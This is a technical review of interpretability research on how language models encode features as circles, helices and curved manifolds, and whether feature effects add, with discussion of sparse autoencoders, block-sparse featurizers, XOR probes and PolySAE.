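Suppose the seven days sit evenly on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at angle 0 and each later day 51.4° further round. Projecting onto a single direction gives only how far each point extends along it. Along Monday's own direction, Monday is at 1, Tuesday and Sunday are both at 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday at −0.22, and Thursday and Friday at −0.90, so three pairs of days coincide. Turning the direction by 13° separates the pairs, but puts the days in the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. One direction can therefore distinguish seven exact points, but it doesn't preserve which days are neighbours. If the points filled the whole circle, every value except the two extremes would correspond to two different angles.

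Two coordinates give the angle exactly. They also make calendar arithmetic a linear map, because "two days later" is a rotation by 102.9°, which takes Monday to Wednesday and Saturday to Monday. On a straight line from Monday to Sunday, moving two steps from Saturday would land past Sunday instead of on Monday.

### Circles for days and months

Any two one-dimensional features span a plane, so finding points spread across a plane does not prove that a network has a two-dimensional feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, by Engels and colleagues, therefore defines when a multidimensional feature is reducible. It is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts a and b such that either the parts are statistically independent, p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), as latitude and longitude might be for place names, or the feature is a mixture of separate cases, in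 one of which b stays at zero. A code with one axis per dog breed is such a mixture, because a single dog is never on two axes. A feature that no rotation and shift can split in either way is irreducible.

Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that any projection can place in a narrow band around zero. A circle should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

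To find candidates, Engels and colleagues grouped the dictionary directions of a sparse autoencoder by cosine similarity, rebuilt GPT-2's activations from one group at a time, and scored the resulting point clouds. Among 1,000 groups, the days of the week ranked 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. All three lay on circles in calendar order. The researchers had already picked out these circles by eye, so the ranking is better evidence that the test agrees with their judgement than that it can discover such features on its own. They could not explain why so few of the other high-scoring groups were interpretable.

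GPT-2 has the circles but gets most calendar arithmetic wrong. It correctly answered 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and 10 of 144 about months. Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143, so Engels and colleagues ran their interventions on those two models. They fitted a linear map from the activation's first five principal components to a circle. Within the circle's plane, they moved the activation to the point for another day, and they replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the entire activation from a prompt about that day.

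They also tried points that don't correspond to any day, at radii from 0 to 2 and a hundred angles. In Mistral's fifth layer, the answer depended mainly on the angle. This is good evidence that the model uses the plane as a whole, at least for this task, and stronger evidence than the picture of a circle.

### Seven points or a ring

It is less clear whether the circle is continuous between the days. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, which suggested that the angle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but interpreted them differently. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as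 "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did.

Their interventions are harder to reconcile with a continuous ring. In prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. They also moved the activation around the circle in equal steps at layer 2, and the model's later activations and output barely changed near each day but changed quickly in between. Steering at layer 28, close to the output, gave a smoother response, which may explain why earlier work on late layers found a continuous transition.

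When a sentence was uncertain about the day, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed near the line from the ring's centre to one day, so these sentences did not fill the gaps between days either. The activation moved towards the centre as the odds became more even. For days two apart, its average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius.

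Gupta and colleagues caution that part of the step pattern comes from the scores the model gives to weekday words in its output, and that weekdays have only seven values, so colours might behave differently. Still, their results bring the weekday code closer to the planted-feature formula than the word "circle" suggests. Seven fixed directions in one plane, with at most one active at a time and a coefficient for confidence on each, would produce seven spokes. A generator of the form a = Σ c_i d_i + b can do this. SynthSAEBench would not, because it pushes its directions apart, and neighbouring days would have a cosine similarity of 0.62. The stronger cases against one dimension per feature involve quantities with many more values.

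### Number helices

A whole number is both a size and a string of digits, and a network that adds numbers needs both. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. Along one direction, the activation for a number a grew roughly in proportion to a, but a Fourier analysis also showed strong repetition every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore modelled the activation as a fixed matrix C times a list of nine functions:

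B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

A number a can be represented by its position on several circles with different periods, plus a straight part, which is a itself. The straight part stretches the circles into a shape called a generalised helix. For example, 37 lies seven tenths of the way round the circle with period 10, at the same point as 7 and 47. On the circle with period 2 it shares a point with the other odd numbers, and on the circle with period 100 it is 37 hundredths of the way round.

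To test whether the models use this shape, they ran a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activation with the helix fitted to the right one, and measured how far the score of the right answer rose. They compared the helix with inserting the whole correct activation and with the nine principal components, which are the directions of greatest variation. The table gives the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J:

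| Task | Whole activation | Nine components | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

For addition, the helix does better than the principal components, even though the components come from the data and the helix from a formula. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it fits any arrangement of the numbers. For division, multiplication and the small equation, the helix does worse than the components. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that numbers may have further structure that those tasks use.

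### Counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in prose that the researchers had wrapped at fixed widths from 15 to 150 characters. To predict where a line breaks, the model must keep count of the characters since the last break, even though the text never states that count and the model reads tokens of varying length.

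Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations after the first layer for each of the 150 counts. The averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of its variation took six dimensions. A linear probe on the same activations predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, which on its own would suggest a feature with one direction. As in the earlier example of (c, c²), the probe captures the part of the curve that rises steadily and misses the turns.

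Two tests show that Haiku uses the six-dimensional subspace. Replacing that part of the activation with its average for another count changed whether the model broke the line, and deleting it increased the model's error mainly where the next token was a line break. Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why one dimension would not have been enough.

One reason to use a curve is resolution. If a network stored 150 counts at equal steps along a straight line, the vectors would have very different lengths, but transformers repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard length. After rescaling, the points differ only in angle, and all 150 must fit within 180°. A winding curve keeps the vectors at similar lengths and neighbouring counts further apart.

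The other reason is that curves help an attention head compare the count with the line width. The head compares vectors with a dot product. If the count i and the line width k each had one direction, the dot product would be proportional to i × k, which grows steadily and has no peak near the end of a line. With curves, the head can rotate one curve against the other so that each count lines up with a width slightly larger than itself. In Haiku, the highest cosine similarity between the vectors for count and width is about 0.25 before this rotation and nearly 1 after it. Several heads with different offsets together estimate how many characters remain.

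Even a very good probe score could not have distinguished this curve from a line. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, an R² of 0.985 would leave a typical error of about five characters. Gurnee and colleagues also trained 150 separate probes, one per count, and these had a typical error of five as well.

### More curves in Llama 3.1 8B

These examples come from tasks that researchers chose because they expected structure. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied nine concepts in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They filled templates such as "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside" with a range of values and plotted the main components of the activations. Days formed a circle, years a helix, geography a branching tree, and colours a bowl-shaped surface on which hue varies around the bowl and lightness varies with height. They label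 temperature, age, formality and sentence length as lines, and political bias only as a one-dimensional continuous quantity. Such a line may bend, but where it is nearly straight, a single direction is enough to represent it, so the nine concepts are not equally strong evidence against the linear formula.

Bhalla and colleagues also steered the model along five of these concepts. They averaged the activations in five to ten bins along each concept, moved the activation in small straight steps from one average to the next, and tracked the words the model predicted. As they steered toward higher temperatures, the probabilities shifted smoothly through words such as "cold", "warm" and "hot", so positions along the curve affect the output. They report no comparison with steering along one straight direction, so the experiment cannot show that the bend matters. The weekday results also give reason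 for caution about smooth steering in later layers.

### The sum survives

Lee and colleagues list the day circle and the number helix among the counterexamples to the strong linear representation hypothesis, which is correct if the hypothesis requires each feature to have a single direction. Defenders reply that a circle in a fixed plane, added to the other features, is still linear in Olah's sense, where features add and grow stronger by scaling. Engels and colleagues grant this in a footnote, where they call their features linear because each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and non-linear only because that subspace has more than one dimension.

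The measurements mostly support the reply. On scaling, the first principal component of the groups that Engels and colleagues found acts as an intensity that sets the circle's radius, so the whole shape is closer to a cone. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, the radius shrinks as doubt increases. The evidence on addition also comes from Gupta and colleagues, who took excerpts of web text ending in a weekday and swapped in the other six days. Different contexts mostly shifted all seven points together, as a sum would, and scaled them to some extent, but did not rotate them. Removing each excerpt's common shift reduced the scatter among points for the same weekday from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius.

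Numbers and character counts behave similarly. Kantamneni and Tegmark could model the activation at the last token of a sum as helix(a) + helix(b) + helix(a + b), where the last term represents the answer as a separate feature. Near the end of its computation, Haiku represents the characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Gurnee and colleagues added the average vectors for the two quantities, drew a flat boundary through the sums, and used it to predict line breaks in real text with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These results don't rule out interactions, because much of the evidence rests on averages over many prompts, and averaging would hide an extra term that appears only in particular combinations.

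Bhalla and colleagues write the generalised formula as an additive mixture of manifolds:

x = Σ f_i(m_i), summed over a small set S of active features

Here m_i is a point on the manifold of feature i, such as an angle on a circle, and f_i maps that point into activation space. If every manifold is a ray, f_i(m_i) is a number times a fixed direction, and the formula becomes the one behind SynthSAEBench. If the manifolds are curves, the one-dimensional assumption no longer holds, but the contribution of feature i still depends only on m_i. Bhalla and colleagues present the formula as a setting for proofs and do not claim that real networks satisfy it.

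### What a sparse autoencoder does with a curve

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its input as a sum of directions with coefficients of zero or more, so it can represent a planted circle in two ways. The first uses three directions spaced 120° apart and rebuilds every point exactly as a sum of its two nearest directions. This needs few latents but more total activity. At a point halfway between two directions, both coefficients are 1, for a total of 2, whereas a latent pointing straight at that point would need a total of only 1. The second way is to spread many latents round the circle and use one at a time. The average error is then 18% of the circle's variation with four evenly spaced latents, 5% with eight and 0.6% with 24. A training penalty on activity favours this second solution when there are latents to spare.

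Bhalla and colleagues call it capture when a small fixed group of latents, no larger than the dimension of the manifold's subspace, fires together and reconstructs the whole manifold. In tiling, each latent covers its own stretch of the manifold, as Haiku's ten character-count latents do. One fires for counts of roughly 35 to 55, the next fires for 45 to 65, and for most counts two are active. Dilution is a mixture of capture and tiling in which many latents overlap, some local and some broad, and no small group reconstructs the whole manifold.

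They also prove that a dictionary can capture a manifold if it contains k directions that span the manifold's k-dimensional subspace and no two of its directions have a cosine similarity above 1/(2k − 1). This limit is one third for a circle and 0.09 for a curve in six dimensions, like the one for character counts. The average overlap between nearest neighbours in SynthSAEBench is 0.15, which exceeds the limit for six dimensions. The proof also assumes an idealised encoder that may use negative coefficients, so a circle needs only two directions rather than the three needed above. Capture may still be possible when these conditions fail, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

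To see what training does in practice, Bhalla and colleagues built a benchmark of 48 planted manifold features, with six variants of each of eight shapes (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments). They placed each feature in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space and rescaled it so that none dominated. Each sample was the sum of four randomly chosen features, with almost no noise. They then trained sparse autoencoders with 512 latents on two million samples, allowing between 3 and 25 active latents at a time, and measured how well a few latents reconstructed each feature's contribution.

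Capture was best when the autoencoder could use about four latents at once, the same as the number of active features. With fewer, latents served unrelated manifolds. With many more, redundant latents accumulated on each manifold, causing dilution. Even with four latents, capture was only partial. The eight shapes need 2.6 dimensions each on average, so fully capturing four of them takes ten or eleven active latents. The best setting also depends on the measure. When Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents by which ones fire together, the groups were cleanest with 8 to 16 active latents.

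Sparse autoencoders of five designs, trained on Llama 3.1 8B, showed dilution. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction of a manifold well beyond the number of dimensions it occupies. To represent calendar years, most autoencoders had some latents that tracked the last digit, firing every ten years, and others that tracked the decade. The ten-year pattern resembles the period of 10 in the number helix. Individual latents differed between autoencoders, but together they traced much the same shapes.

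Engels and colleagues looked for curves by grouping latents with similar directions, but latents that cover distant parts of a curve can point in different directions. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping latents for colours, days and temperature. Grouping by similarity of direction failed, and grouping by statistics of which latents fire together separated the three concepts best. The test was small, with three latents per concept. The best method also recovered temperature, colours and political bias without labels, and found a curve for measurement uncertainty in scientific texts that nobody had looked for.

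### Tiling at the expense of rare features

Tiling would be harmless if latents were unlimited. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) modelled the case where they are limited in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. In their model, training distributes N latents among the features to minimise Σ p_i L_i(n_i), where p_i is how often feature i occurs and L_i(n_i) is the loss on it when it has n_i latents. For a feature with one direction, a single latent removes all the avoidable loss. If every feature has one direction, the best allocation is therefore one latent for each of the N most frequent features.

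An autoencoder can keep reducing its loss by adding latents to a curved feature it has already found. Suppose the loss on a feature with n latents falls as n^(−β), and feature frequency falls with rank i as i^(−(1+α)). If α is smaller than β, extra latents on common curves soon reduce the loss less than latents on rarer features would, and the number of features found grows in proportion to N, the total number of latents. If β is smaller than α, extra latents continue to go to the common curves. The number of features found then grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so the share of latents that represent new features falls towards zero as the autoencoder grows. In one simulation, it was enough for the most frequent feature alone to be curved. An autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, which leaves about 97 million latents on that one curve.

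Whether real autoencoders are in this situation depends on α and β, whose values are unknown. Michaud and colleagues leave the question open, but their experiments give some reason for optimism. Autoencoders trained on points from a sphere of fixed radius kept reducing the loss by tiling, in some cases with thousands of latents. When the radius varied between 0.5 and 2, they did not tile, and the loss levelled off early. The intensity component and the experiments on uncertainty both show that the weekday circle varies in radius. If other feature manifolds resemble it, the worst case may be rare. The analysis also assumes that features lie in perpendicular subspaces and that each latent serves only one feature. Superposition violates these assumptions.

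### Blocks in place of directions

If the trouble comes from building curves out of single directions, one remedy is to use small subspaces instead. The block-sparse featurizer, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2026, replaces each dictionary direction with such a subspace, called a block. It keeps only the few most active blocks and lets all the directions inside them vary freely, so a single block can represent a whole circle.

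Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested this on a planted dataset called the Manifold Zoo. It has 64 straight features and 64 curved ones in 128 dimensions, and each of its 300,000 samples is the sum of four features. They matched each feature to the block or latent whose firing follows it most closely, then computed the R² between that unit's output and the feature's true contribution. "Grouped" in the table means that they combined the latents of an ordinary sparse autoencoder after training, by two statistical methods.

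| Method | Features fire independently | Features fire in correlated groups |
|---|---|---|
| Single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Latents grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Latents grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The gap between 0.36 and 0.77 overstates the advantage of blocks, because a single direction can account for at most half of the variation around a circle, even with perfect training. The grouped latents are a fairer comparison. They come within 0.12 of the blocks when features fire independently, but fall further behind when features fire together, because the grouping then treats separate features as parts of one.

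The setup also favoured the blocks. There were twice as many blocks as features, each block had three dimensions, enough for the most demanding shapes, and the number of active blocks equalled the number of active features. Even so, some features split between two blocks, which tended to hold perpendicular parts of the same curve. The features that split changed from one training run to the next. When Jerpelea and Ananthram allowed eight active blocks instead of four, every feature split. A new selection rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90 in the correlated setting. They also found that most features in two real vision models, DINOv3 and CLIP, were spread over several blocks.

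Both testbeds generate samples with essentially the same formula. For each active feature, they multiply a point on the feature's manifold by the basis of its subspace, and they add up the results. Where SynthSAEBench adds c_i d_i, with c_i a single number, these testbeds add z_i V_i, with z_i a short list of coordinates. They can test whether a method handles features of more than one dimension, but not how it handles one feature changing what another contributes, because no term in the formula depends on two features. As in SynthSAEBench, this is true even when the features' firing is correlated.

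### Regions instead of directions

The additive mixture already describes activations as a Minkowski sum, which is the set of all points formed by adding a member of one set to a member of another. In 2025, Fel and colleagues proposed that concepts are regions that combine in this way (the Minkowski representation hypothesis). Their argument starts from how attention works.

An attention head gives each earlier token a weight α_j of zero or more and outputs the weighted average Σ α_j v_j of the tokens' value vectors. The weights add up to 1, so the output always lies in the convex hull of the value vectors, which is the region they enclose. If a head's value vectors stand for "cat", "dog" and "horse", its output lies in the triangle with those three corners. Equal weights on cat and dog, with zero on horse, put it at the midpoint of the edge between cat and dog. A layer adds the outputs of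 its heads, so the combined output lies in the Minkowski sum of their convex hulls.

In this picture, a concept's value is a point within a bounded region. Doubling the vector for "cat" generally gives a point outside the triangle, which the head could never have produced, so scaling does not express more of the concept. The hypothesis therefore conflicts with the scaling half of Olah's definition, which the day circle satisfies, but keeps addition between regions.

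This arithmetic is not enough to get from attention to stable concepts. A head's value vectors change with every text, so its region stays the same only if those vectors stay close to a limited set of corner points. A transformer's activations also include contributions from earlier layers and from the layers between attention steps, and these contributions are not averages.

Regions would also make planted features harder to recover. If two features are always present together, adding a fixed vector to every point in one region and subtracting it from every point in the other leaves their sums unchanged, so the activations alone cannot determine where either region lies. Bhalla and colleagues prove a related result about dictionaries whose entries are points and whose coefficients add up to 1, like attention weights. Such a dictionary can cover the combined shape of two manifolds, but each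 of its points then represents a combination of the two features. To separate the features, they suggest giving each one its own group of coefficients that add up to 1.

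## Features whose effects do not add

Circles and helices take up more than one dimension, but their contributions can still add to those of other features. Nothing in a transformer's design enforces this addition, and several of its basic operations interfere with it.

### A test with four activations

To find out whether features A and B add, compare four activations that differ only in which of the two are present:

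h(A, B) − h(A) − h(B) + h(neither)

The effect of A on its own is h(A) − h(neither). The effect of A when B is present is h(A, B) − h(B). The expression is the second effect minus the first, so it is zero when B does not change A's effect.

*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) uses the features "star" and "coffee" as an example because together they suggest Starbucks. Suppose a text with neither feature gives (1, 1, 0), one with only "star" gives (4, 1, 0), and one with only "coffee" gives (1, 3, 0). "Star" adds (3, 0, 0) and "coffee" adds (0, 2, 0), so if the effects add, a text with both should give (4, 3, 0).

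- If it gives (4, 3, 2) instead, the test returns (0, 0, 2). The combination has produced a component in a direction that neither feature uses.
- If it gives (2.5, 3, 0), the test returns (−1.5, 0, 0). There is no new direction, but "star" has only half its usual effect when "coffee" is present.

The second outcome is consistent with the testbed formula, because a generator can produce it by changing a coefficient, as SynthSAEBench does with parent-scaled strengths. The first outcome would require adding a term to the formula.

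When features have more than two values, researchers apply the same idea through a two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA). They put the average activation for each combination of values in a table and write each cell as the sum of an overall mean, a row effect, a column effect and a remainder, which is the interaction. In a two-by-two table, the interaction in each cell is a quarter of the test's result, with alternating signs.

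### Where a transformer creates interactions

Each layer of a transformer adds the outputs of an attention block and then a feed-forward block to a running activation called the residual stream. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) writes a token's activation as a sum of four terms: the token's initial vector, everything attention has added, everything the feed-forward blocks have added, and constants. These terms correspond to parts of the network rather than to features, and the vector that one feed-forward block adds may depend on "star" and "coffee" jointly.

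The first cause of non-additive effects is normalisation. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, set out the standard layout, in which each block receives a normalised copy of the residual stream. Let "star" contribute (3, 0) and "coffee" (0, 4), and suppose normalisation divides the activation by its length. With "star" alone, the block receives (1, 0). With both, the length is 5 and the block receives (0.6, 0.8). Raising "coffee" from 4 to 7.2 makes the length 7.8, and the block's input for "star" falls to 0.38, although "star" still contributes 3 to the stream. The result is still a weighted sum of the same two directions, so normalisation by itself causes the second kind of interaction, without a new direction. BERT, an older model, normalises after each addition to the stream, so the stored activation changes too.

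Feed-forward blocks can create new directions. Their neurons add up weighted inputs and set negative totals to zero. If "star" and "coffee" are each 0 or 1, a neuron that computes max(0, star + coffee − 1) responds only when both are present, and the test on its output gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The block then multiplies that output by a direction set for that neuron during training. Many newer models also have multiplicative gates in these blocks. These gates take two linear readings of the same activation, pass one through a nonlinear function, and multiply the two entry by entry. If one reading tracks "star" and the other "coffee", their product is large only when both are strong.

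Attention multiplies features that belong to different tokens. The softmax function turns a head's dot products into its weights, which sum to 1. If a head attends to only two earlier tokens and their dot products are equal, each gets a weight of 0.5. If a feature of the first token raises its dot product by 1.1, the weights become 0.75 and 0.25, so the second token contributes half as much as before even though it hasn't changed.

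*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) gives a measured example of such sharing. Where attention combined two tokens, the activation was close to the average of the activations for each token alone, so each token contributed about half as much as it did alone. These effects add if turning a feature off means swapping its token for another, because the swap shifts the average by the same amount whatever the other token in the pair is. If it means removing the token, the effects don't add, because the remaining token's contribution doubles.

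### How large the interactions are

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made the most direct measurement in *Everyone Was Right*. They studied 78 English words that occur as both noun and verb, such as "walk", and 49 nouns that occur as both subject and object, averaging each word's activations separately for its two uses. They then split these averages into an effect of the word, an effect of the class (noun or verb, subject or object) and an interaction. They tested six models with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Three were from the Pythia family, and three were trained on amounts of text closer to what a child encounters.

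No table of averages from real text is exactly additive, so sampling noise would look like interaction. In one table from *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, fitting row and column effects would leave 13/23 (57%) of the variation unexplained even if the numbers were random. Houghton and colleagues therefore split the occurrences of each word into two halves, computed every effect in each half, and counted only what the halves had in common.

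| Component | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 0.66–0.85 | 0.83–0.90 |
| Class | 0.04–0.08 | 0.05–0.10 |
| Interaction | 0.10–0.24 | 0.05–0.09 |

Each entry gives a component's share of the variation between the averages, as a range over the six models. The interaction is at most 0.009 in the initial embeddings and grows with depth, as one would expect if the layers create it. Additive effects account for at least three quarters of the variation in every model. But for nouns and verbs, the interaction, which an additive account leaves out, is larger than the class effect, which a single direction for "verb" would capture.

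The interaction accounts for only 2–8% of the total variation between occurrences. The word accounts for 19–38%, the class for 1–3%, and the remaining 56–72% is specific to the surrounding text.

Houghton and colleagues also removed the shared class direction from the activations and trained linear probes on what was left to tell each word's uses apart. In the largest Pythia model, the probes reached 94% for nouns and verbs and 84% for subjects and objects, where chance is 50%. Some of this accuracy may reflect meaning more than grammar. The noun "train" and the verb "train" refer to different things, and a model could have ordinary features for railways and for exercise. Houghton and colleagues did not change the interaction to test whether the model's output depends on it.

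Song and Zhong split activations from GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2 into a mean, an effect of position, an effect of the text and a remainder. The position and text effects were nearly orthogonal in most cases, but this doesn't show that they add. Because each combination of text and position occurs only once, the remainder includes the effect of the token's identity as well as any interaction. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) avoids this problem by averaging over every combination of task and token, and measures the interaction by its share of the explained variance.

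A related test compares steering directions, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) extracted directions for single personality traits and for pairs of traits, then measured how much of each pair's direction lay outside the plane of its two single-trait directions. This residual was half as large as for unrelated directions, so the single traits explain part of the pair's direction, but it was still substantial in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Errors in estimating the directions would also increase the residual, so it is weaker evidence of interaction than Houghton and colleagues' tables.

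### Linear probes for "exactly one of the two"

A debate on the forum LessWrong turned up interactions between features, though the participants weren't trying to measure additivity. The XOR of two features is true when exactly one of them is present. If A and B add, then h(A, B) + h(neither) equals h(A) + h(B), so a linear probe's readings for the first pair have the same total as its readings for the second. To classify XOR correctly in all four cases, the probe would need both readings of one pair above its threshold and both of the other below, which would make the totals unequal. The best linear probe therefore gets three of the four cases right, or 75% if all are equally common. If a probe does better, the four-activation test is not zero along that probe's direction.

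In 2024, Marks reported in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* that such probes work on Llama-2-13B. He took true and false statements about cities, some containing "not", and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. Linear probes detected with near-perfect accuracy whether exactly one of "begins with Alice" and "contains not" was true. There is no evident reason for a language model to compute that. When he shuffled the model's weights, the probes no longer beat the 75% baseline, which suggests that their success depends on training and not just on the large number of dimensions.

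The finding raised a problem for linear probes. Suppose a probe learns to detect A from examples in which B is always absent. On those examples, A and "A XOR B" are identical, so if both are equally prominent, the probe will learn a mixture of the two that fails when B is present. Probes often work on new data, so the XOR components are presumably weaker than those for the features themselves.

One commenter suggested that the model need not compute XORs. The vector for A may come out slightly different when B is present because both features use the same attention heads and compete in the softmax, or because the same neurons are already partly saturated. This explanation requires only interactions that the architecture already produces. The artificial-language experiments of Houghton and colleagues support it. They trained small networks on languages in which word and class had strictly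 additive effects. Networks without a nonlinear function cannot develop an interaction, but those with a ReLU (which sets negative values to zero) often did. The interaction was tiny, with a median share of 0.0056 in the widest networks, but it was reliably different from zero in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% or so that noise would produce.

Another explanation in the thread is that early layers may compute many combinations of features because some will be useful to later layers and it is not yet clear which. Both explanations could be true, and Marks's results do not distinguish between them.

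It is also uncertain how general the finding is. A commenter who tried a similar experiment with product reviews on another model got over 90% for each feature but at most 75% for the XOR, no better than the baseline. In Pythia-70m, a very small model, the probes scored above 75% only in the last layer at one stage of training. Readers also objected that the city dataset was so small that the training and test sets might depend on each other, and Marks reran the probes on 10,000 newly generated inputs to check.

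*Compressed Computation* (2025) later examined a toy model in which both a feature v₁ and its XOR with v₂ can be read linearly. The vector that reads the XOR is about 2.4 times as long as the one that reads v₁, calculated from the paper's weights. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so a probe that could use either will tend to use v₁. That would explain how XORs can be readable yet do little harm to ordinary probes.

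### Binding by multiplication

The interactions so far could all be side effects, but an older theory holds that a network needs them. Adding features for "Mary", "John", "lover" and "loved" gives the same vector for "Mary loves John" as for "John loves Mary". Smolensky proposed tensor-product binding in 1990 to fix this. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses the usual terms "role" for a place in a structure and "filler" for whatever occupies it. Tensor-product binding multiplies every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector.

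Let Mary be (1, 0) and John (0, 1), and let the lover role be (1, 0) and the loved role (0, 1). Binding Mary to the lover role gives a table with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and binding John to the loved role gives one with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). "Mary loves John" is the sum of these tables, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), while "John loves Mary" has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Multiplying the "Mary loves John" table by the lover role's vector returns Mary's vector, (1, 0). The four-activation test, applied to a change of filler and a change of role, gives the difference of the fillers times the difference of the roles, which is zero only if the two fillers or the two roles are identical.

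*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) adopts the hypothesis that language models store structures in this form, as a sum of bound pairs:

h = Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

Here fᵢ is a filler, rᵢ is its role, and ⊗ is the multiplication just described. A linear map can always recover the fillers if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. The onion code of the small recurrent networks fits the formula, with single numbers (1, 0.4, 0.16 and so on) as its roles. These numbers are multiples of one another, so this guarantee doesn't apply.

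The theory still fits the linear formula if each pair of filler and role counts as one feature. Filler and role multiply within a pair, but the pairs add, and "Mary as lover" always contributes the same vector. The whole representation can therefore be described as a sum of fixed directions.

### PolySAE

An ordinary sparse autoencoder has to do exactly that. It can give Starbucks a latent of its own, or it can activate "star" and "coffee" and reconstruct their sum. Koromilas and colleagues wanted a dictionary that keeps the two parts and also represents what their combination adds. Their PolySAE leaves the linear encoder as it is and extends the decoder:

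x̂ = b + y₁ + λ₂y₂ + λ₃y₃

The term y₁ is the usual weighted sum of directions. Of the other two terms, one is built from products of two latents and the other from products of three. The numbers λ₂ and λ₃ are learned, and when both are zero, PolySAE is an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

With 16,384 latents there are 134 million pairs, and a separate 768-dimensional direction for each would take about 100 billion numbers. PolySAE therefore shares directions between pairs. For GPT-2, the decoder forms 64 weighted sums of the latents, squares each sum, and multiplies each square by its own output direction. Squaring u₁z₁ + u₂z₂ gives u₁²z₁² + 2u₁u₂z₁z₂ + u₂²z₂², and the middle term contains the product of the two latents. Cubing similarly gives products of three latents. This low-rank constraint keeps the extra parameters to about 3%. The squares also contain z₁² and z₂², which make a single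 latent's contribution change direction as the latent grows, even when no other latent is active. Some of the new terms' effect may therefore not come from interactions.

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary sparse autoencoders of three designs on activations from four language models, always with 64 active latents. Their main measure is a probing score, the F1 score of a classifier that uses only the one latent whose average differs most between the classes. They used six classification tasks, such as recognising the topic of a news story, and the table averages the scores over tasks and designs.

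| Model | Ordinary | PolySAE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 11.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 9.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 8.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 3.3 |

The reported "8%" is the average gain in percentage points. The gain shrinks as the models get larger. It also falls to about 5.5 points on average when the classifier may use five latents, because ordinary sparse autoencoders benefit more from the extra latents. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, the ordinary version is about seven points ahead with five latents.

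A better probing score means that single latents match the tasks' human-chosen categories more closely, but it does not show that the activations contain products. Reconstruction error is more direct evidence, since a decoder with interaction terms should reconstruct activations better if they contain interactions that the ordinary decoder misses. PolySAE's error is lower in three of the twelve comparisons, equal in two and higher in seven. The differences are small, and the ordinary dictionaries may already have latents for the most common combinations. Still, the interaction terms did not capture anything noticeable that the linear terms had missed.

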